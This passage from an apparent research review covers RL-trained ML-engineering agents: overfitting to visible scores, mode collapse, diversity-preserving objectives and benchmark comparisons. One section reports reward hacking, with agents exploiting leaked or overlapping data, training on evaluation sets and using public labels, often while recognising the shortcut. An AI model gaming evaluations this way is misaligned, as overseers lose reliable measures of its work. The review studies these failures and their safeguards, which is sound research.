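*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger problem in longer runs. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly edited a training script, and edits that raised a score visible to the agent were kept. After 300 rounds, the visible gains were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate evaluations. In one task, the agent tuned a small language model on grade-school maths. The model's accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points on the visible maths problems, but by only about 4.5 points on science questions and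 harder maths problems.

This difference might mean that grade-school maths doesn't transfer well to science questions, so He and colleagues also ran a random search that drew its edits from a fixed list. On the same maths task, it raised the visible score by only 5.6 points, but about 74% of that gain (4.1 points) carried over. The adaptive agent doubled the random search's visible gain but got almost nothing extra on the other evaluations.

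The two studies' findings are compatible because Bertran and colleagues test on new examples from the same dataset, while He and colleagues test on other, related benchmarks. The agents in the second study probably specialized in one benchmark more than they memorized its examples. Longer runs may increase this specialization. In a single run of 1,000 rounds on another task, the share of the gain that carried over fell from 46% to 31%.

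Noisy evaluation can also look like overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gap is luck, because choosing by test score favors submissions that happen to suit the test set. *AIRA2* concludes that bugs, badly parsed scores and changing data splits caused the apparent overfitting in earlier work.

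### How common reward hacking is

Yang and colleagues, Tian and Yang, and Si and colleagues describe exploits but do not measure how often they occur. The available rates come from prompted agents. These rates are still relevant to training because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the starting policy already samples.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) built three artificial prediction tasks with a shortcut hidden in the data. In one, the training and public test sets contain records from the same users, and each user's answers share an offset that the features can't predict. An agent can look up a user's past answers and score well, but the method fails on a hidden test set with new users. Across seven models, two language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest,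 20.8%.

In half of the runs, the only instruction was to improve the public score. Looking up past answers is a sensible method if the same users will appear again, so it is debatable whether doing so in these runs counts as hacking. In the other half, the prompt included a warning against leakage and overlapping records, and the exploitation rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Most models also showed that they recognized the problem in the large majority of the runs where they exploited it.

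Some rules work better than the *BAITBENCH* warning. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), 403 of 1,326 runs exploited a public score, and more capable agents did so more often. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), an explicit instruction not to use the public labels mostly stopped this behavior. That instruction forbids one easily recognized action, whereas the *BAITBENCH* warning requires the agent to judge whether a statistical pattern is legitimate.

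Other benchmarks use more realistic research tasks. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) covers 48 research repositories, and an audit flagged up to 47.9% of runs from one family of agent configurations. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents fine-tune language models and must not train on evaluation data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly did so on one benchmark, whose evaluation data was labeled "train". This may have been unintentional, but the inflated score would earn the same reward either way.

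The rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the task. Prasad and colleagues found it in 82.5% of runs on the task with overlapping users, but in only 16.3% of runs on a task with random labels, where no method could beat guessing without cheating.

### What the safeguards cover and what they miss

*RewardHackingAgents* (2026) distinguishes between compromising an evaluation by changing the code that computes the score and compromising it by using held-out data during training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues guard against both. They set aside 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final solution. A separate container computes the scores, and the agent never sees the labels in either set.

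Isolating the evaluator doesn't help when the shortcut is in the data the agent is allowed to use. The *BAITBENCH* evaluator was read-only, but agents could still exploit the overlap between users. Catching this requires test data without the overlap, so the designers have to anticipate the shortcut.

Limiting the feedback can reduce overfitting. In one experiment, Bertran and colleagues tell the agent only whether a new model beats the best so far. The agent's whole knowledge of the validation data is then a list of yes-or-no answers. There are only so many possible lists, which limits how many different models the data could lead it to. With $N$ possible lists, $n$ validation examples and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, the measured error rate is within

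$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 5,000 examples and 50 submissions, the guarantee is 2.4 percentage points at the first recorded improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

This restriction didn't hurt the prompted agents, which did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But it may hurt performance in reinforcement learning, where the size of an improvement is part of the training signal. Liu and colleagues' agent, for instance, improved much less with a binary reward than with the scaled one.

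He and colleagues let the agent see full scores, but every ten rounds they check a second evaluation and undo recent edits if the two results diverge too much. With this check alone, the share of the visible gain that carried over rose from 44% to 67%. On a third evaluation that no part of the system had used, the share rose from 41% to 62%, so more than a third of the visible gain still did not carry over.

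Cai et al. and Zhou et al. report results on new tasks, which prevents luck on the training data from inflating the published score. This wouldn't expose a program like the one for the tweet task, which earned a genuine score on hidden answers. Someone would have to read the code to notice that it never trained a model.

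## Why training narrows what the agent tries

A policy that starts with varied ideas can lose them during training. When Si and colleagues trained a model to propose research ideas, the average result improved but the best result didn't. By the end, nearly all its proposals for nanoGPT were versions of two simple changes.

### A better average, the same best result

Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B separately on two tasks. One was to lower nanoGPT's loss within 25 minutes of training, and the other was to improve a GRPO program that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. For each task, Qwen3-30B received a single prompt containing the baseline code, then wrote out its reasoning and an idea in English.

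An automated executor receives the idea without the reasoning. A language model drafts ten code changes in parallel and can revise any that don't fit the existing code up to twice. The executor takes the first change that fits and runs the experiment. Training updates the policy but never the model that writes the code.

On the GRPO problem, the reward is the maths model's validation accuracy; on nanoGPT, it is the reciprocal of the validation loss. An idea that fails to run earns 0. Each update compares 256 ideas on the GRPO problem, using one GPU per idea, or 128 ideas on nanoGPT, using eight per idea. A nanoGPT update can therefore occupy 1,024 GPUs.

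The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the GRPO problem after 40 rounds, and from 0.194 to 0.246 on nanoGPT after 68. The best reward in each round went up and down without a clear trend.

Much of the higher average probably came from fewer failures. The nanoGPT baseline scores 0.307, and the best solution from a separate search scored only 0.318. If working ideas scored about the same as the baseline, the averages imply that 63% of ideas ran successfully at the start and 80% at the end. Si and colleagues describe the change as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but those figures are reciprocals of averages that count failed ideas as zero.

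In the first nanoGPT round, 51 of the 128 proposals were either to replace RMSNorm with LayerNorm (two ways of rescaling signals inside the network) or to average the weights of recent checkpoints. In the last round, these two ideas made up 119 of the 128 proposals. Neither idea was necessarily bad, and the best solution from the separate search also averaged checkpoints, along with several other changes.

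The policy's reasoning became much shorter, while the ideas stayed about the same length. Over the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those that followed the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning produces more complex ideas, which fail more often, so training favors shorter reasoning.

### Why the average favors safe ideas

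Suppose a safe idea scores 0.5 and runs successfully 95% of the time, while a bold one scores 0.9 but runs only 30% of the time. Their average rewards are

$$0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.30 \times 0.9 = 0.27$$

Training to maximize the average score favors the safe idea, but someone who can try an idea several times and keep the best result should prefer the bold one. The table shows the expected best score, assuming each try succeeds or fails independently.

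| Tries | Safe idea | Bold idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.499 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.848 |

The ideas from the separate search show a similar pattern. Si and colleagues had a language model sort them into changes to existing settings and changes to the algorithm. The resulting nanoGPT losses are below, where lower is better.

| Model proposing ideas | Settings, average | Settings, best | Algorithm, average | Algorithm, best |
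|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

For all three models, changes to settings did better on average, but the best algorithmic change was at least as good as the best change to settings. This is partly because the models proposed many more algorithmic changes, so there were more chances for one to do well. On the GRPO problem, Sonnet's best result came from tuning settings.

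Two features of the experiment probably made the narrowing worse. First, the model that writes the code never improves, so the policy can reduce failures only by proposing ideas that are easier to implement, whereas an agent that writes its own code can also learn to implement harder ones. Second, with one prompt per problem, the policy never needs more than one good answer. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' idea-proposing model had to make suggestions for many different tasks, and it kept almost the same variety across six broad categories after training.

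### How a small lead grows

Training can also favor one solution over another that is equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a simplified policy that chooses among outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ and advantages $a_i$. If training follows the gradient of the average reward exactly, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

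Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its current probability, so common outcomes get more reinforcement. Suppose a policy's ideas crash and earn 0 half the time, and otherwise work and earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.25, so every working idea has an advantage of 0.25. If one working idea has a probability of 0.4 and another 0.1, their terms in the equation are 0.1 and 0.025. The gap between their probabilities therefore grows, even though both ideas earn the same reward.

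Sinha and colleagues argue that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal. This claim is too strong if it means that every outcome earns the same reward, because all advantages would then be zero and the equation predicts no change. A common solution gains probability over an equally good but rarer one only while worse outcomes keep the average reward below what the two solutions earn. Crashes provide many such outcomes in ML engineering.

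This narrowing is hard to reverse because training can't reinforce ideas that the policy no longer samples. If the probability of an idea appearing in an attempt falls from 1% to 0.1%, the share of 128-attempt groups that include it drops from about 72% to 12%.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this on puzzles and programming problems with several correct answers, using a program that identifies which type of solution the model found. Training Qwen2.5-3B reduced the variety of its correct answers in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, the number that it solved in more than one way fell from 73 out of 128 to as few as 22.

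Agents can also narrow their search without any weight updates. In the 500-round editing runs by He and colleagues, a frozen model kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. A model's habits and the history of edits that worked can therefore have an effect similar to that of reinforcement learning.

Some narrowing is a sensible response to what the agent has learned. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents looking for ways to correct bad behavior in language models usually converged on one training method partway through a run. They still gained the last fifth of their final score after converging. It is unclear whether they would have gained more by continuing to explore.

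### New wording, same method

Measures of wording can miss this narrowing. *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose improvements to machine-learning systems. The model first learned to imitate successful changes from a code repository's history. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to a verifier, a model trained to predict how useful a change would be.

During reinforcement learning, measures of wording changed by 2% to 8%, while measures of the variety of methods changed by 18% to 29%. A more accurate verifier made the narrowing worse. As its accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the share of ideas from the most common family of methods rose from 49.1% to 58.8% and then 62.5%. Zou and colleagues suggest that an accurate verifier rewards the currently favored family more consistently.

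Both the average and the best of eight ideas improved on the training task, at least by the verifier's scores. On other tasks, the average fell slightly and the best of eight barely changed. Narrowing doesn't always prevent the best result from improving, but it can make what the policy learns less useful on other tasks.

This casts doubt on one of the three remedies Si and colleagues tried for the GRPO problem, which was to penalize ideas that shared many words with ideas from the previous round. Similarity stayed steady and the average reward rose, but not clearly faster than in the main run. A policy could avoid this penalty by describing the same method in new words.

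In another attempt, they added a reward of up to 0.3 for longer output. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward didn't rise. The bonus was about as large as the average reward for accuracy, so the policy could earn as much by writing more as by producing better ideas. They also tried adding past attempts and their results to the prompt, again without a significant early improvement. They stopped all three runs early, so the results are weak evidence of how the remedies would perform over a full run.

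### Searching with a stronger model

Evolutionary search worked better. Si and colleagues started with a batch of new ideas and ran them all. In the next round, half of the proposals combined the strengths of ideas that beat the baseline, and the other half had to differ from a random sample of earlier ideas. The share of proposals that combined successful ideas gradually increased in later rounds.

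Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the GRPO problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that assigned the same problem. It also found the nanoGPT solution that almost halved the time to reach the target loss. The search tested about 500 ideas on the GRPO problem and 800 on nanoGPT, whereas reinforcement learning tested roughly 10,000 on the GRPO problem and 8,700 on nanoGPT.

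These results show that better ideas were available, but they don't show that search is better than reinforcement learning, because the search used Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 models, which are much stronger than Qwen3-30B. A fairer test of the search itself had GPT-5 generate the same number of nanoGPT ideas with and without feedback from earlier rounds. The version with feedback did clearly better from the second round on.

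Search also has limits. Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding improvements, but Sonnet and GPT-5 mostly stopped finding them early on. Sonnet found its 69.4% solution in the third round by simplifying GRPO and tuning its settings, then kept working on the same approach.

### Giving rare ideas more reward

One way to preserve variety during training is to divide each reward by how common the outcome is. Sinha and colleagues call this inverse probability scaling:

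$$\tilde{r} = \frac{r}{\hat{p}(o)}$$

where $\hat{p}(o)$ is the share of the group that reached outcome $o$. Suppose all eight ideas in a group earn 0.5, six of them average checkpoints and two change the attention mechanism. Plain GRPO gives every idea an advantage of zero. With scaling, the rewards are 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 and 0.5/0.25 = 2, so the common idea gets an advantage of −0.58 and the rare one +1.73.

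In the simplified setting, the policy can settle at choosing each idea with probability proportional to its reward. The agent then still tries alternatives, but it may not favor the best one enough. On nanoGPT, an idea that earns 0.318 would be only about 4% more likely than one that matches the baseline's 0.307. The designers would need a reward that separates such scores more widely.

The method also needs outcomes that repeat. If all 128 programs in a group count as different, every reward is multiplied by 128, and GRPO's normalization cancels the change. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, therefore divide by the number of similar outcomes, with closer ones counting more:

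$$\tilde{R}_i = \frac{R_i}{\rho_i}, \qquad \rho_i = \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is a vector that represents outcome $i$, and $h$ sets how close two outcomes must be to count as similar. In a navigation task with four equally good destinations, a policy trained with GRPO went to the same destination every time. With density scaling, the policy went to each destination between 24% and 26% of the time.

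Neither paper reports results on ML experiments. Sinha and colleagues used grids, molecules, and puzzles with several valid hypotheses, while Shekhawat and colleagues used navigation and prompts for image generators. For code, the hard part is finding a distance measure that reflects the method a program implements rather than how the code is worded.

Zou and colleagues avoid distances by labelling each idea with a family of methods. Their remedy, SPOD, lowers the rewards of families that usually score well and raises those of families that usually score badly:

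$$\tilde{R}_i = R_i - \beta\, s(G)\,\varphi(c_i)$$

The term $\varphi(c_i)$ measures how far the family's usual reward is above or below that of other families, $s(G)$ is the spread of rewards in the group, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The best idea in each family keeps its original reward, so a strong idea doesn't lose reward for belonging to a popular family.

SPOD was tested on records from the nanoGPT speed contest. The test measured whether a model's ideas matched the families of methods in those records, and it did not involve running the ideas.

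| Training | Top idea in the right family | Share of the most common family |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| GRPO | 21.7% | 62.1% |
| SPOD | 43.5% | 33.5% |

Most of SPOD's advantage over GRPO comes from avoiding the damage that GRPO did to the fine-tuned model. SPOD improves only slightly on SFT, and the figures in the first column are consistent with a difference of one case out of 23.

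SPOD was also tested in real training runs on Alibaba's recommender system. The share of prompts for which at least one of the top three ideas lowered the loss rose from 79% to 83%. For the top idea alone, it rose from 68% to 69%. This is the most direct evidence that encouraging diversity can help with ML experiments, but the benefit was modest.

Another option is to keep training on solutions that the policy has stopped sampling. d'Aliberti and colleagues store the first correct example of each solution type and train on all the stored examples equally, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. This raised both accuracy and variety on their benchmark. It would suit ML engineering in that training on a stored program doesn't require running it again. But their benchmark identifies solution types automatically, and ML engineering would need another way to identify them.

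### Training for the best of many attempts

Other methods change the objective so that it favors the best attempts over the average. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on a single problem and keep only its best solution. For a given starting solution, *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes their objective as

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

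This is close to the average reward when $\beta$ is near zero, and it approaches the highest reward the policy can reach as $\beta$ grows. In the earlier example, the bold idea scores higher than the safe one once $\beta$ exceeds about 2.3.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that no constant $\beta$ worked well across tasks, so they adjust it for each group. They raise it until the weights $e^{\beta R}$ are as concentrated as they would be if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. This keeps the signal strong late in training, when improvements are small. Like GRPO's normalization, it would amplify differences that are due only to luck. This matters less when the reward is a program's precisely measured running time than when it is a validation score on a small dataset.

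They also start new attempts from promising earlier solutions. The table shows a GPU program's best run time in microseconds when they change either the objective or the reuse of solutions.

| Training | With reuse | Without reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Objective favoring the best, adaptive $\beta$ | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| No training | 2,061 | 5,352 |

With reuse, training on the average reward was hardly better than no training, while the objective favoring the best attempts cut the run time by 42%. Without reuse, neither objective helped much. Each figure comes from the best program in a single run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

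The tests cover GPU programs, mathematics, programming contests and removing noise from single-cell data, which is the closest of the four to ML engineering. On one held-out single-cell dataset, the trained model's program scored 0.71, compared with 0.70 for an evolutionary search and 0.62 for the best of 25,600 independent attempts. The tests didn't compare objectives on that task.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces TailRL, a method that does not require choosing a value for $\beta$. TailRL divides the reward scale into many small steps and splits the credit for each step equally among the attempts that reached it. Suppose two of eight attempts crash, five safe ones score 0.5 and one bold one scores 0.9. Six attempts share the credit up to 0.5, getting 0.083 each, and the bold one also gets the remaining 0.4. TailRL then subtracts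 the group's average credit from each attempt's credit.

| Attempts | Reward | GRPO advantage | TailRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crashes | 0 | −1.53 | −0.11 |
| Five safe ideas | 0.5 | +0.27 | −0.03 |
| One bold idea | 0.9 | +1.71 | +0.37 |

GRPO reinforces the safe ideas because they beat the average. TailRL slightly discourages them, because too many attempts reach the same score.

TailRL's expected update combines the gradients for the best of one, two, three and more attempts, weighted 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In a test on making programs faster, the model trained with GRPO ended up copying the original program, which is safe but improves nothing. The best of 1,024 attempts by the TailRL model ran 7.7 times as fast as the original. The other tests covered locating objects in images, mazes and graphical interfaces, not ML experiments.

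The drawback of such objectives is that they need more samples. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that, in general, learning to maximize the best of $K$ attempts takes $K$ times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. The nanoGPT run by Si and colleagues already needed up to about 29,000 GPU-hours (8,700 ideas at 25 minutes on eight GPUs). With $K = 8$, it would need eight times as much compute, which is more than most groups have.

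A reward with large bonuses for excellent results can favor bold ideas without a new objective. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, train an agent on real Kaggle tasks with a reward of about 2 for a gold medal, 1 for silver or bronze, −0.4 for a valid submission without a medal and −1 for an error. If the safe idea wins no medal and the bold one wins gold, their average rewards are

$$0.95 \times (-0.4) - 0.05 = -0.43 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.30 \times 2 - 0.70 = -0.10$$

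so even training on the average favors the bold idea. Du and colleagues also add a bonus for entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens. Their agent's medal rate rose from 37.9% to 72.7%, but this reflects the whole recipe, including supervised fine-tuning. In the nanoGPT test by Zou and colleagues, an entropy bonus didn't reduce the narrowing. The most common family made up 64% of ideas with the bonus and 62% without it.

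### A better objective or a better executor?

The narrowing may instead happen because the executor can't implement complex ideas. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave language models a summary of Si and colleagues' findings and asked them to choose between two next steps. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to work on the learning objective, arguing that the executor already ran over 90% of ideas. GPT-OSS 120B chose to improve the executor, because the success rate was lower for complex ideas. Si and colleagues recommend both a more capable executor and better learning algorithms.

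Whether an idea runs depends partly on the executor. On the GRPO problem, Claude 4.5 Sonnet successfully ran 84% of its own ideas, but only 42% of the same ideas ran when GPT-5 implemented them. In the earlier example, the bold idea's average reward would match the safe idea's if a better executor raised its success rate from 30% to only 53%. Above that rate, training on the average would favor the bold idea without any change to the objective.

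A better executor would also help in cases where changing the objective can't. Rewarding the best of many attempts favors a bold idea only if some attempts at that idea succeed. If the idea needs a library that the executor can't install, every attempt earns 0.

But execution failures can't fully explain the narrowing. Zou and colleagues trained a policy with rewards from a verifier that predicted results without running any code. That policy also narrowed, and it narrowed more as the verifier improved. In the nanoGPT experiment, the weak executor probably explains why the policy settled on simple ideas, while the objective explains why it settled on so few. Repeating that experiment with a stronger executor and the same GRPO objective would test this. If the objective is the main cause, the proposals should still converge, but on more ambitious ideas.

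## How well trained agents do on new tasks and in new scaffolds

Studies of trained agents use different models, tests and measures, so their headline results can't be ranked against each other. The table lists results from five studies. The medal rates are for the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite.

| Study | Model size | Training tasks | Test tasks | Time per test task | Evaluations | Headline result |
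|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 7B | 9 | 3 of the 9, and 10 new | 30 minutes | 8 attempts per task | 16.4% average gain over the starting scripts |
| Yang and colleagues | 3B, one model per task | 1 | The same task (12 in all) | 1–3 days, including training | 3 | 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8B to 30B | 848 synthetic | 22 new | 4 hours per program | 1 | Medal rate up from 13.6% to 22.7% (8B) and from 13.6% to 27.3% (30B) |
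| Cai and colleagues | 30B | 134 | 22 new | 12 hours | 3 | Medal rate up from 27.3% to 51.5% |
| Du and colleagues | 35B | 288, plus scientific tasks | 22 new | 12 hours | 3 | Medal rate up from 37.9% to 72.7% |

### ML-Agent against GPT-5

Liu and colleagues describe their 7-billion-parameter agent as comparable to agents that use GPT-5. Its average gain across 13 tasks was 16.4%. GPT-5 gained 18.1% in the MLAgentBench scaffold, 21.0% in AIDE and 19.1% in ML-Master, another search scaffold. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, gained between 6.8% and 13.1%.

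ML-Agent had trained on three of those tasks. The table, calculated from the published results for each task, separates them from the new ones.

| Agent | 3 held-in tasks | 10 held-out tasks | Held-out, without denoising and whales |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Agent | 18.0% | 15.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5, MLAgentBench scaffold | 28.8% | 14.9% | −0.8% |
| GPT-5, AIDE | 35.8% | 16.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5, ML-Master | 34.8% | 14.4% | 8.3% |

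On the new tasks, the small ML-Agent's average is level with GPT-5's. GPT-5's overall lead comes almost entirely from the three tasks that ML-Agent was trained on, mainly CIFAR-10.

However, two tasks, denoising documents and identifying whales, dominate ML-Agent's held-out average. Without them, GPT-5 is ahead in two of the three scaffolds. GPT-5's negative average in the MLAgentBench scaffold comes from leaf classification, where it made the starting script 46% worse on average, with a standard deviation of 117 points across eight attempts. GPT-5 did better than ML-Agent on six or seven of the ten tasks in every scaffold, a count that these extreme results don't distort.

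Relative gain also depends heavily on how bad the starting script is. No agent improved the toxic-comment script by more than 0.4%, while the best agent improved the whale script by 90%.

The test conditions also favored ML-Agent. Liu and colleagues gave every agent the same time limit and number of code changes, which suits a model trained on 15-step attempts better than it suits AIDE's long searches. The comparison with the untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is more convincing, since that model gained at most 1.4% in any scaffold. The trained agent costs less than a cent per attempt.

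### One model per task

The 22% lead that Yang and colleagues report over Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't show how well their models would do on new tasks, because they trained and tested each model on a single task. This is closer to running a long search and storing its progress in the weights than to training a general engineer. They leave generalization to future work. Tian and Yang's separately trained models have the same limitation.

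Some of the trained model's lead comes from failures by Claude. On one task with tabular data, Claude averaged 0.645 with a standard error of 0.315, so at least one of its three runs probably went badly wrong. GPT-4o, given 100 hours in the same scaffold, scored 0.957 on that task, slightly above the trained model's 0.951. The trained model's 47% improvement over Claude on this task contributes about 4 percentage points to its 22% average improvement.

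Yang and colleagues write that their model had the best final score on 8 of the 12 tasks, but by the scores in their table it was best on 7.

### What a few medals can show

In Zhou and colleagues' test, training raised the 8B model's medal rate from 13.6% to 22.7%, or from three medals to five on 22 tasks. If the trained and untrained models differed on only two tasks, the trained model would win both by chance a quarter of the time. The 30B model went from three medals to six, also in a single evaluation.

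The reported results for the 14B model are inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues list a medal rate of 18.2% for the untrained model, or four medals, but its bronze, silver and gold rates add up to six medals. The trained model won five, so training either raised or lowered the medal count by one, depending on which figures are right.

Cai and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times, which makes their result much stronger. Based on the spread between runs, their 24-point gain has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so luck in the evaluations is unlikely to explain it, although the evaluations cover only one training run. Their agent's score of 51.5% is close to GPT-5.2's 56.1%, a difference of one task, and the two have almost identical HumanRank scores.

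Medals also add noise because a tiny difference in score can decide them. In MLE-bench Lite's cactus-spotting competition, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that a submission scoring 0.99996 wins no medal there, although it ranks at the 87.7th percentile. Medal rate and average rank can also put two agents in opposite orders. In the same paper's tests on 17 competitions, plain AIDE won gold 11.8% of the time and a modified version 5.9%, but the modified version ranked 10.4 percentile points higher on average.

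Chan and colleagues also list known problems with 5 of the 22 Lite tasks. In three, the top leaderboard score is very close to the median. The fourth has a sample submission with missing columns. The fifth is the pizza-request task, where a field in the data reveals the outcome, and Chan and colleagues recommend dropping it. An agent that noticed this field could score a perfect 1.0. Yang and colleagues' agent scored 0.66, so it evidently didn't notice the field.

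### How much the test setup matters

Two of the studies tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the same 22 tasks and got very different results.

| Model | Zhou and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 27.3% | 51.5% |
| Trained model's rate as a share of Claude's | 86% | 85% |

Zhou and colleagues ran the models once in a ReAct loop at temperature 0. Cai and colleagues used a loop of drafting, debugging and improving, gave each task 12 hours and averaged three runs. Neither study tests these differences separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

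The difference in setup affected medal rates about as much as training did. Zhou and colleagues' trained 30B model has the same medal rate as Cai and colleagues' untrained one. Both training methods raised the Qwen model from a little under half of Claude's medal rate to about 85% of it. The close match is partly luck, since Claude won only seven medals in Zhou and colleagues' test, and one more or fewer would change the ratio noticeably. Still, the gap between Cai and colleagues' 51.5% and Zhou and colleagues' 27.3% isn't good evidence that Cai and colleagues have the better training method.

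Another possible difference is access to the grader. Zhou and colleagues' instructions for the scoring tool use the cactus task, one of the 22 test tasks, as their example. If the tool was available in the final test, the agents saw scores that MLE-bench normally withholds. This would make all the models' medal rates harder to compare with results from elsewhere, though it wouldn't favor the trained models over the others in the same scaffold.

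Scores vary by similar amounts even when the model's weights are frozen. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* reports that a better combination of search strategy and editing operations raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), an agent won medals on 40.9% of the tasks in a single pass from a cold start, and on 77.3% over a longer campaign in which it accumulated reusable skills. This 36-point gain is larger than the gain from training in any of the five studies.

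The way researchers count repeated runs also affects the medal rate. *ScienceFlow* (2026) lists 54 of the 75 tasks in the full MLE-bench, or 72%, as having a medal in at least one of three runs, but correctly computes its headline medal rate from each run separately. If an agent had an even chance of a medal on every task, counting the best of three runs would raise its medal rate from 50% to 87.5%.

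### The strongest trained agent

Du and colleagues' agent, MLExpert, has the highest medal rate of the five. It learns from what they call execution windows. A window contains everything the agent does between one experiment's result and the next, such as reading the data, writing a plan, editing the script twice and running it. All these actions share the reward for that run. A file read that leads to a better script therefore gets credit, which it wouldn't under ML-Agent's single-step reward. Training also doesn't have to wait for a 12-hour attempt to finish.

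The medal-based reward also increases by 0.2 if the score has risen since the last valid submission, and decreases by 0.2 if it has fallen. Training uses this reward directly as the advantage, so it doesn't need a group of parallel attempts from the same state, and a slow experiment doesn't hold up seven others.

Most of MLExpert's improvement came from imitation, however.

| Stage of training | Medal rate | Added by this stage |
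|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, untrained | 37.9% | – |
| SFT on general coding and tool use | 47.0% | 9.1 points |
| SFT on ML engineering and scientific tasks | 62.1% | 15.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 10.6 points |

The second stage used successful attempts by larger models, mainly GLM-5.2. Together, the two SFT stages account for 70% of the gain. Reinforcement learning added the equivalent of 7 medals over 66 task attempts (22 tasks, three attempts each). Ordinary GRPO and PPO on whole attempts both made the fine-tuned model slightly worse, at 56.1% and 60.6% respectively. MLExpert is therefore strong evidence that a 35-billion-parameter model can learn this work, but only moderate evidence for teaching it with reinforcement learning.

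### New kinds of task

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether more training tasks help. They ran ML-Agent's reinforcement learning on three, six and nine tasks, and the average gain on held-out tasks was about 3%, 6% and 16%, compared with almost nothing before reinforcement learning. The last three training tasks appear to have helped more than the first six, but most of the increase from six to nine tasks could come from a sudden improvement on one held-out task, whale identification, which contributes 7.3 points to the final average. Liu and colleagues report only averages for the smaller training sets, so it is unclear whether it does.

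ML-Agent's held-out tasks are still Kaggle competitions with the same tools and a working script to start from. Du and colleagues tested MLExpert on work that differs more:

- **NatureBench Lite** has ten tasks based on papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. MLExpert matched the published result on seven and clearly beat it on five, while the untrained model matched it on four and clearly beat it on none. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trained another model from the same starting point, reports seven and three.
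- **Designing a program around a language model.** The agents improved a program that uses GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to solve competition mathematics. On problems from other years, MLExpert's program solved 43.7% and the untrained model's 23.3%.
- **Improving one part of an algorithm** in a fixed research pipeline. MLExpert did better than the untrained model on 10 of 12 tasks, worse on one and the same on one.

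These results make it unlikely that MLExpert learned only Kaggle tricks. The NatureBench result shows less transfer than it appears to, though, because the fine-tuning data included 224 attempts at scientific tasks that Du and colleagues had built the same way as NatureBench's. On the mathematics program, the SFT-only version reached 38.1%, so imitation again accounts for most of the gain.

### New scaffolds

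A model trained in one scaffold may learn habits that work only in that scaffold instead of learning ML engineering. Zhou and colleagues tested this by moving their models from ReAct to AIDE and to AIRA, a scaffold that lets researchers combine search strategies with editing operations. The table shows the models' medal rates on MLE-bench Lite, converted to medals out of 22.

| Model | Scaffold | Untrained | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only |
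|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | ReAct | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 14B | AIDE | 6 | 4 | 7 |
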